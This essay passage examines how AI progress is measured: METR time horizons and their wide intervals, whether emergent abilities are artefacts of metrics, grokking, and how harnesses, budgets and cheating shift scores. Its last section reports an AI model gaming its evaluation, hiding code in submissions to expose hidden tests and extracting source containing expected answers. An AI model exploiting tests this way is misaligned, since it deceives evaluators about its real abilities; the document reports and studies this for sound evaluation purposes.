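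METR's chart has a logarithmic vertical axis, so a horizon that doubles at regular intervals appears as a straight line. METR first estimated a doubling time of 7 months, and Kwa and colleagues saw signs that it shortened to about 4 months in 2024. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which has more long tasks and drops some flawed ones. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the new trend at about tenfold growth a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth a year means a doubling every 3.6 months.

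The new trend comes from fewer models than the old one. METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available and others, such as GPT-2, would have needed major changes to the test software. It also left out models that were far behind the best when they came out. The new estimates mostly fell within the confidence intervals of the old ones.

### What happens when the long tasks run out

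To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs both tasks the model usually completes and tasks it usually fails. Most tasks in the original set took people 8 hours or less, according to a METR progress report (2026). Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of at least 8 hours from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, but 31 is still a small number for measuring models that complete many of them.

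Suppose a test has 20 one-hour tasks, 20 four-hour tasks and four 16-hour tasks. A model solves 18 of the one-hour tasks and 15 of the four-hour tasks. The table shows how the horizon, fitted with the same kind of curve, changes with the number of 16-hour tasks the model solves.

| 16-hour tasks solved | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 9 hours |
| 2 of 4 | 16 hours |
| 3 of 4 | 58 hours |
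| 4 of 4 | over 90,000 hours |

The last figure is about 45 working years. With all four solved, success rates hardly fall as tasks get longer, so the fitted curve is almost flat and reaches 50% only at an absurd length. The same problem appears in milder form in real results. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the best models at the time, and pointed out that one or two extra successes would noticeably raise a model's horizon.

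METR estimates its uncertainty by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws a new random sample of tasks from the set, refits the curve and records how much the horizon varies. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper limit is much further from the estimate than the lower one, even in relative terms, because the set has too few harder tasks to rule out a very long horizon. The interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is lopsided for the same reason.

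The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice the roughly 6-hour estimate for GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. But the lower limit for Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, below the estimate for GPT-5.2. Lee quotes METR's David Rein warning that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, reached a time horizon of about 16 hours, which Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes as the upper end of what METR could measure. At that point, METR's analytical choices matter more. One of them is regularization, a penalty statisticians often use to keep a fit from producing absurd values by pulling estimates towards moderate ones. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its regularization had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on early models. This made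 the recent part of the trend less steep, although the models themselves hadn't changed.

### Are these the right tasks and the right success rate?

More long tasks would narrow the intervals, but METR's critics also object to the kind of task it uses. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart gives almost no information about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers, because METR's tasks are too unlike real work. Much of his evidence comes from METR's own paper. A program scores every task, so the tasks leave little room for judgement. None involves working or competing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize a single mistake.

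METR has always acknowledged these differences, so the dispute is mainly about how far readers can generalise from the results. The evidence supports Witkin's caution. The same method gave similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* describes METR's hope for an "omnibenchmark", a measure for almost any model and task. If a model can have a 4-hour horizon in programming and a 4-minute one in using a screen, no single horizon can describe what it can do. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons are also much shorter on real research tasks inside companies.

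Witkin also objects that METR timed too few people and drew them from a biased sample of its own peers. The whole scale depends on those times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in them affect the results. METR had treated the average time of successful attempts as exact, which ignores people who tried and failed. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, however, never changed by more than 10%.

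An error that affects every task in the same proportion doesn't undermine the trend, because it shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. If METR's testers were all twice as fast as typical professionals, every horizon would be half as long as it should be, but horizons would still double at the same rate. An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the slope. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, recent models' horizons would be too low, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

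Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to the 50% success rate. He argues that reliability is the main weakness of these models, and that a model that fails half the time has not shown that it can be relied on. Opus 4.5's horizon falls from 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success to 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Extending a logistic curve through those two points gives a 95% horizon of about 2 minutes, but this is a rough extrapolation, and a few faulty tasks among the short ones could make it far too low.

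Marcus also says that Mythos did not exhaust METR's tasks, because they could still measure much longer horizons at an 80% success rate. He is right that METR can measure the 80% horizon more reliably when the 50% horizon is at the edge of what its tasks can measure. But the 50% horizon still has some use. Witkin himself notes that the two horizons have grown at similar speeds, so over several years the choice between them mostly affects how capable models look rather than how fast they seem to improve.

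For a single release, though, the choice between the 50% and 80% horizons can determine whether we see any progress. Opus 4.5 set a record on the 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models.

### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update on public models' abilities in areas that matter for AI research. Kinniment and colleagues still measured time horizons, but on a new set of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, the new set includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. METR found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

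In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These results partly support Witkin, because models did worse on work that lacked some of the features he had criticised. Training may explain part of the gap. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for successful attempts, which is easiest when a program can check the answer, as it often can in coding and mathematics. Rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised that models did badly on open-ended tasks and welcomed METR's move towards testing models on them.

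But the judgement tasks are more informative about the current level of ability than about its growth. If every design gets the lowest mark, the task can't register improvement. The longer tasks help at the top of the range, but they also make METR rely more on estimates of human time, because few people will spend weeks on a task just so that METR can time them. An error that affects only the longest tasks could distort the trend.

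METR had already tried a measure based on money instead of time. Its expenditure horizon, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which a person and an AI system achieve the same improvement. The AI system achieves more than the person only on budgets smaller than this. METR tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a volunteer competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimates that human contributors need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed.

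Six AI models each tried to improve an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The measure has no pass mark, so it should be slow to saturate. But it covers only one project so far, and METR considers its figure for the cost of human work very uncertain.

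### Does a steeper line mean faster progress?

Hours, dollars and index points can give different answers to the question of whether progress is accelerating. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale predicts METR's horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85), using the formula

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The table starts with GPT-4's capability and adds 0.55 units a year, the average rate they found.

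| Year | Capability | Gain | Horizon | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | | 4 minutes | |
| 1 | 2.15 | 0.55 | 29 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 2 | 2.70 | 0.55 | 3.6 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 3 | 3.25 | 0.55 | 28 hours | 24 hours |

Capability grows at a constant rate, but the horizon grows by a factor of 7.6 every year, so the third year adds almost 60 times as many minutes to it as the first. The same models would therefore produce a straight line on a chart of capability, a steepening curve on a chart of the horizon in minutes, and a straight line again on a chart of the horizon with a logarithmic axis.

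Calculus shows where the extra acceleration comes from. If g is the formula that converts capability C into another unit, the acceleration in the new unit is

g″(C) × (C′)² + g′(C) × C″

where C′ is the rate of progress and C″ is its acceleration on the original scale. When progress on the original scale is steady, C″ is zero and the second term disappears. Any acceleration that remains comes entirely from the shape of g.

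No mathematical fact determines which unit is right. On METR's logarithmic axis, every doubling is an equal step, but going from one minute to two and going from one week to two may not be equally hard. Someone who can manage a two-week project may need few new skills to manage a four-week one. If so, horizons could begin to double faster even if models kept improving at the same rate. A model that could complete tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, so a trend that reached that point would have to curve upwards even on a logarithmic chart.

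Anyone claiming that progress has accelerated therefore needs either a reason to prefer their unit or evidence that holds when the unit changes. A sharp bend can be such evidence. If progress suddenly doubles in speed on a certain date, the slope just after that date is twice the slope just before it on any smoothly related scale, because the conversion multiplies both slopes by the same amount. Ratios of average rates over longer periods, such as the estimate that Anthropic's scores have recently risen 1.9 times as fast as before, can change with the scale.

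Developers release models months apart and every score contains some error, so a sharp bend can be hard to tell from a gradual curve. The case for a change in 2024 is stronger because it appears on two scales, with growth becoming 1.95 times as fast on Epoch's scale and 1.75 times as fast on METR's logarithmic scale. METR's horizon was not among the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues combined, so neither result just repeats the other. But most of the tests behind both have answers that are easy to check, and a change confined to that kind of work would show up on both scales.

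## Can the choice of metric create or hide a sudden jump?

Epoch and METR both build their scales from scores, and each score depends on a metric that someone chose before any curve was fitted. A badly chosen metric can show a sudden change that didn't happen in the models, or hide one that did. Researchers have examined this problem most closely in the dispute over emergent abilities, which seem absent in smaller language models and appear abruptly in larger ones.

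The dispute is about how scores change with model size, and only indirectly about time. Researchers take a family of similar models, from small to very large, and plot their scores against size. Size can mean the amount of computation used in training or the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A steep rise on that chart appears as a jump over time if one of a company's models falls below the rise and its next release falls above it.

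### The abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gathered published results from five families of models. It called an ability emergent if scores stay near chance up to some model size and then rise well above chance. Someone extending the trend from the smaller models would have predicted no improvement.

GPT-3 could hardly do three-digit addition until it had 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA until it had 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Wei and colleagues also reviewed the 210 tasks of BIG-Bench, a collection of tests from many contributors. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that their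 catalogue lists 137 emergent abilities.

One of these cases shows how flat scores can mislead experts. The largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had proposed.

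The size at which an ability appears, however, varies between models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues thought better training data might be one reason.

### How exact match turns steady progress into a leap

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word or a digit. Under the exact-match metric, the answer scores 1 if every token is right and 0 otherwise. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that this rule alone could produce many of the reported jumps.

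Suppose an answer has L tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting them all right is p multiplied by itself L times:

chance of an exact match = p^L

The table shows the result for an answer of ten tokens.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number right out of 10 | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
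| 0.80 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

Raising a model's per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 gives it an average of three more correct tokens per answer and adds 11 points to its exact-match score. Raising accuracy from 0.80 to 0.95 adds 49 points, though the model gets an average of only 1.5 more tokens right per answer.

A short test makes the early part of the curve look even flatter. A model with a 0.1% chance of an exact match on each question will usually score zero on 100 questions, and testers would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions for the GPT-3 family, every model scored above chance at arithmetic, including those that had seemed unable to do it.

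To connect p with the size of a model, they use its loss on each token, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A loss of zero means the model was certain and right. Average loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow, often following a power law. Since p equals e^(−loss),

chance of an exact match = e^(−L × loss)

We can use this formula to work out the loss per token behind a published jump in accuracy. Berti and colleagues cite one of the best-known cases, three-digit addition, where accuracy was 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. If the formula holds, each doubling in size cut the loss per token by about 42% between the first two models and about 48% between the last two, so improvement was nearly steady. Much of the apparent suddenness comes from the gap in size between the last two models, since the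 largest is 13 times the size of the one before.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. A model that hasn't learned to carry digits may get several wrong at once, and one that has may get them all right. In the extreme case, where the tokens are either all right or all wrong, the chance of an exact match is p. Raising p from 0.80 to 0.95 would then add 15 percentage points to exact-match accuracy instead of 49. Real errors probably fall between independence and this extreme, so p^L likely overstates the distortion.

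### How many jumps does the metric explain?

Multiple-choice tests have a threshold too. The usual metric gives credit only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. If the probability of the correct option rises from 20% to 30% but a wrong option has 35%, the model still scores zero on the question. A slight further rise that puts the correct option ahead earns full credit.

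Exact match and this multiple-choice rule accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified by hand on BIG-Bench. Emergent abilities appeared under only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. This is suggestive, but it would be more convincing if compared with the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use the two metrics. If nearly all tasks use them, most emergent abilities would appear under those metrics whatever the cause.

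Schaeffer and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they changed the metric while keeping the models' outputs the same. They tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. For answers of four or five digits, exact-match scores rose sharply with model size. When they instead counted how many tokens they would have to add, delete or replace to correct each answer, the same outputs showed steady improvement. Jumps in the LaMDA models' performance also disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

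Researchers could also create jumps by changing the metric. Small image-recognition networks improved steadily at labelling single images, but seemed to acquire an ability abruptly when the researchers gave credit only for labelling several in a row correctly.

Berti and colleagues object that the number of wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They also criticise a statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps across BIG-Bench. The statistic divides the range of a model family's scores by the median step from one model size to the next, and only results above 100 counted as emergent. A family of four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% gets only 8.5. Since percentages can't span more than 100 points, no family whose median step is 1 point or more could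 pass. This objection doesn't affect the 92% figure, which comes from the list identified by hand.

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, a research institute at his university, that "the mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." The paper says more cautiously that some earlier claims appear to be mirages, and it explicitly does not deny that language models can have emergent abilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

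### Do any jumps survive a smoother metric?

Wei and colleagues had anticipated the objection in their original paper. On three BIG-Bench tasks with written answers, they replaced exact match with metrics that give partial credit, and all three tasks still showed a jump. But some of those metrics can also change abruptly. BLEU, which was designed for translation, compares short runs of words with a reference answer, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a perfect three-word answer can score zero because it contains no run of four words. The test therefore shows that exact match can't fully explain the jumps, but the choice of metric still might.

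Wei and colleagues also measured loss on six tasks for LaMDA models with up to 137 billion parameters. Among the smaller models, loss improved with size while scores stayed near chance, which supports Schaeffer's view that the scores concealed progress. On three multiple-choice tasks, however, loss fell on the wrong options as well as the right one. Loss on the right and wrong options diverged only at a larger size, where accuracy rose sharply, so the earlier improvement did not show that the models could tell right answers from wrong ones.

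For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted test scores against pre-training loss, a model's average error in predicting the general text it learns from, rather than against model size. On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, two broad exams and two versions of a set of mathematical word problems, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb.

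The threshold remained when they graded the two exams by the probability that models gave to the correct option, which has no cut-off. The Brier score improved earlier, but they showed that it can improve without any gain in accuracy. On a question with four options, a model that always puts full confidence in the first one has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, half the error, although neither does better than guessing. A continuous metric can therefore make progress look smoother than it is, just as exact match can make it look more abrupt.

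Du and colleagues found a bend rather than a jump, with scores rising gradually as the loss fell below the threshold. The threshold of 2.2 does not apply generally, because loss depends on the training text and on how it is divided into tokens. The same loss also does not guarantee the same abilities when conditions change. Berti and colleagues cite later work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well but differed dramatically in what they could do.

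### The same model, trained again

Most charts of emergent abilities show one training run for each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) repeated the training many times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines a model's starting values and the order of its training data. In one experiment, they trained 200 very small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

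At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The probability of success rose fairly gradually with model size. A researcher who trained one model per size might see a sudden breakthrough, a steady rise or an erratic line, depending on which runs succeeded.

Suppose models of four increasing sizes have a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of learning a skill, and each trained model either learns it fully or not at all. The average over many training runs rises by 20 percentage points from each size to the next. But a researcher who trains only one model of each size has a 54% chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success, and the size at which it happens depends partly on luck.

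The two clusters also appeared when Zhao and colleagues graded each answer by the loss on its worst token, which changes continuously, so exact match alone did not produce them. This metric is still demanding, since a single bad token determines the result, but it has no pass mark that could split similar models into separate groups.

They tried to reproduce the effect in real language models by resetting the last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and training it further from 80 different starting points. When 10% of the new training data came from MMLU, some runs scored near zero on the exam and others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The runs also clustered in their loss. A version with 1.5 billion parameters reached the higher level every time. The clusters differed mainly in whether a model had learned to answer in the required format, so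 the experiment shows that learning this format can be all or nothing, but it is much weaker evidence about how models learn the subjects.

Pooling results from many unrelated models can hide sudden jumps. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang that analysed two sets of public results, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. This is reasonable evidence that models don't all gain an ability at the same size, but weak evidence against jumps within a model family, because an average over many families would look smooth if each one jumped at a different size.

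Nobody has repeated the seed experiments on the largest models, where a single run is too expensive to do 80 times. The controlled evidence for real thresholds comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the evidence about luck between random seeds comes from much smaller ones. How far either applies to the models now in use is unknown.

### Learning that the score does not show

An average can also hide a sudden jump. Pre-training loss is averaged over every kind of text, and a particular skill may affect very little of it. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and the loss on those tokens suddenly falls from 5 to 0.1 when a model learns it. The overall loss falls by about 0.0005, too little to notice. If the model learns thousands of such skills at different times, the average can fall smoothly even though each skill arrives abruptly. Michaud and colleagues proposed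 a theory of this kind, which Schaeffer and colleagues find very interesting but think needs more study.

Gu and colleagues found a threshold of this sort in how models learn facts, in an experiment summarised by Berti and colleagues. They mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. Below a critical share of biographies, the model memorised almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. There was also a sharp change as the models grew, visible in the loss as well as in accuracy.

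A score can fail to show what a model is learning, as in a phenomenon known as grokking. Power, Burda and colleagues described it in *Grokking* (2022), where they trained small networks on arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. In one case, a network trained on half of a division table answered that half almost perfectly within 1,000 training steps, but showed very little sign of being able to answer the other half until about 100,000 steps. After nearly a million steps, it had mastered both halves. Researchers who stopped training early would have concluded that the network had only memorised the answers.

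Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out what was happening during a flat stretch like this. They trained a tiny network to add numbers, with sums that wrap around at 113, and then analyzed the finished network. It had learned to represent numbers as angles and add them by combining rotations, using only a few frequencies.

Knowing this, the researchers could go back through the training and measure two things that the test score didn't show. To see how well the rotation method worked on its own, they removed everything except the important frequencies from the network's output and measured its loss. To see how much the network still relied on memory, they removed only those frequencies and measured its loss on the training examples.

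The network spent about 1,400 passes through the data memorising answers. Over the next 8,000 passes, it gradually built the rotation method, while its ordinary test results barely changed. It then discarded the memorised answers over about 4,600 passes, and the test results did not jump until then.

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained networks to determine whether an odd or even number of certain inputs were switched on, with no indication of which inputs mattered. Accuracy stayed flat for a long time and then rose sharply, but the networks' internal values had been moving steadily towards the solution.

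These findings come from networks far smaller than any commercial model, on problems with a neat mathematical solution. Du and colleagues also note that grokking happens after a network has memorised its training data, whereas large language models usually see most of their text once and never fit all of it. They think a model could still master some patterns, such as addition, long before it learns the rest. Berti and colleagues report that Abramov and colleagues produced grokking on questions that need several real-world facts to be combined, but only after adding extra facts to the training data.

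Some researchers think emergence shouldn't be identified from scores at all. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell would use the word only when someone has identified a simpler internal mechanism that explains the new behaviour, and Berti and colleagues adopt this view. The rotation method is a good example of such a mechanism. Researchers have never examined most of the 137 abilities on the original list in this way, so whether those abilities meet the stricter definition remains open.

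### Smooth, predictable and gradual are different claims

Schaeffer and colleagues describe progress under the right metric as "smooth, continuous, predictable". People who repeat the argument often add that there is therefore little reason for surprise. This combines three claims, any of which can be true without the others: that the underlying change is smooth, that someone could have predicted it, and that its practical effect is gradual.

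Researchers who claim that progress is smooth need to specify which quantity changes smoothly. In Zhao's addition experiment, the probability of success rose fairly smoothly with model size, but each model either had the skill or largely lacked it. With enough metrics to choose from, a researcher can often find one that improves steadily. The Brier score, for example, can do so while a model learns nothing useful.

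Even a smooth change may be hard to predict. Suppose a forecaster had only the three-digit addition scores of 1% at 6 billion parameters and 8% at 13 billion. Adding the same number of points for each doubling of parameters gives about 32% at 175 billion. Using the exact-match formula and assuming that loss keeps falling at the same rate gives about 72%, much closer to the real result of 80%. But the forecaster would have had to choose that formula beforehand, and because the 1% is rounded, the formula could have given anything from 63% to 81%.

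Better measurements of small models would help with forecasting. Hu and colleagues proposed sampling a model's answers repeatedly until one is correct, which can reveal success rates far too low for an ordinary test to detect. The internal measures for grokking were less useful for this because Nanda and colleagues could construct them only after understanding the finished network. Wei and colleagues found that loss improved before accuracy did, but they could not use the loss to predict the model size at which accuracy would rise.

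The practical effect can be sudden or gradual, depending on what people need from the answer. If one wrong digit ruins a payment, exact match measures what the user cares about, and raising per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the chance that a ten-token answer is entirely right from about one in nine to three in five. Someone who edits a machine's draft would notice a more gradual improvement, because each correct token saves a little work. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric may depend on human preferences and say they know of no study of whether people's judgements have such thresholds.

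An abrupt change can also have little practical effect. The Qwen models that learned the multiple-choice format went from near zero to at least 25% on MMLU, but a model that guesses in the right format is hardly more useful than one that doesn't. We therefore can't judge from a large jump in a score alone how much has changed for users, if anything.

A metric that records partial progress gives reliable early warning only if researchers compare its scores with what a model could achieve by guessing. Exact match may be better for judging whether a system can do a job that allows no mistakes.

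## How much does the score depend on how the test is run?

Even with a well-chosen metric, a score depends on how testers run the model. They choose the harness and the computing budget, write the instructions, and decide what to do if the model breaks the rules. Two testers can give the same model the same questions and report very different scores.

Good elicitation means making these choices so that the model shows what it can do. Suppose a model fixes 60 of 100 software bugs with a harness that keeps losing the model's earlier work. With a better harness, it might fix 75. A failure may be caused by the set-up, but a genuine success shows that the model can do the task, so the score is a lower bound on the model's capability.

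A score is a lower bound on what a model can do only if its successes are real. If the model had seen 10 of its 60 fixes in its training data and copied another 10 from an answer file that the testers left within reach, we know only that it can fix at least 40 without help. It might be able to fix 45 or 75, so its score of 60 is not a lower bound.

### The harness: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

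According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the two harnesses differ in what the model can retain between moves. With the Standard harness, the model retains only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses the record when the game gets long, a process called compaction. OpenAI designed these features for its own models.

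The headline runs also differed in reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model reasons before it acts. The 62.7% came from the highest setting and the 99.9% from a setting two levels lower. The table shows scores for both harnesses at every setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
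| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Changing the harness adds 36 points at maximum effort and 81 at low effort, so adding a fixed amount can't convert one kind of score into the other. Whether the benchmark is saturated also depends on the harness. With the Provider Adapter, every setting scores near the ceiling, and the small differences between them may be noise. The Standard harness still separates most of the settings clearly. The higher headline score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

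OpenAI had already found a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public games with the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that this harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but it uses these settings in its own products.

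News reports of Astra's launch often compared its score of 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a gain of 92 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. With the Standard harness for both models, the gain is 55 points, which is still very large for one release. The other 37 points came from the change of harness.

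### The budget: FrontierMath Erdős

A model may also solve more problems if testers spend more on each attempt or let it try again. FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark from Epoch AI, has 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or helped to popularise, all of which were open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check.

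Scores on this benchmark come unusually close to a true lower bound on a model's mathematical ability. The first models tested could not have memorised the answers, because nobody had found any. The proof checker runs in a separate container and accepts only a proof or disproof of the exact statement, so cheating is very difficult. However, the bound may be far too low, because a model can find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes another Erdős problem that an OpenAI model resolved in an 18-page proof, which took 1.2 million lines to write in Lean.

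In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none. They then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the software, which brought its total to five. The first run cost roughly $20,000, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

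Astra's official score is therefore 3%, although it has shown that it can solve at least 7% of the problems. Only the 3% is comparable with the other four models' scores, because those models did not get the extra attempts. The 7% is a better lower bound on what Astra can do.

Even the official score depended on the spending limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness calculated costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. The unsuccessful attempts, which should have stopped at $300, therefore each cost at least $545. In another attempt, Astra disproved a conjecture that Erdős had posed in 1931, at a true cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom did not count this result because it cost more than $300. With a $500 limit, the same run would have given a score of three.

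The score also depends on the number of attempts. Astra solved two of the five conjectures in only one of its three attempts at each. If its real success rate on such a problem is one in three, a single attempt will fail about 67% of the time, and three attempts will all fail about 30% of the time. When that happens, a conjecture that Astra can solve will look unsolvable. Adamczewski and Bloom made 172 unsuccessful attempts on 56 other conjectures, about three for each, so Astra may be able to solve a few of those too.

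By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Epoch AI lists outside solutions separately and doesn't add them to any model's score. The total of 17 combines results from different solvers with different budgets, so we can't use it to measure how much better the newer systems are than Astra.

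### Cheating: three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating complicated METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same harness.

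METR normally marks these attempts as failures, but it also calculated the results with them left out and with them counted as successes. The table shows its estimates, with 95% confidence intervals where METR gave them, beside an invented example. The example reuses the small test from the section on joining scores, with the same results on the one-hour and four-hour tasks. Of the four 16-hour tasks, the model solves two honestly and cheats on the other two.

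| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | 16 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | about 225 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | over 90,000 hours |

Counting cheating as failure gives too low an estimate if the model could have solved some of the tasks honestly, and counting it as success gives too high an estimate if it could not have solved them all. Leaving the attempts out can also skew the estimate. In the example, it removes half of the longest tasks and keeps only the ones the model solved. Sol's results have the same weakness, because leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that METR had few long tasks to begin with, as only five of its 228 tasks take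 16 hours or more.

METR had earlier put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Depending on how METR treated cheating, Sol was either somewhat behind that model or many times ahead. METR considered none of its three figures a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, citing other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in capabilities. But the trend is weak evidence here, because any particular model could depart from it.

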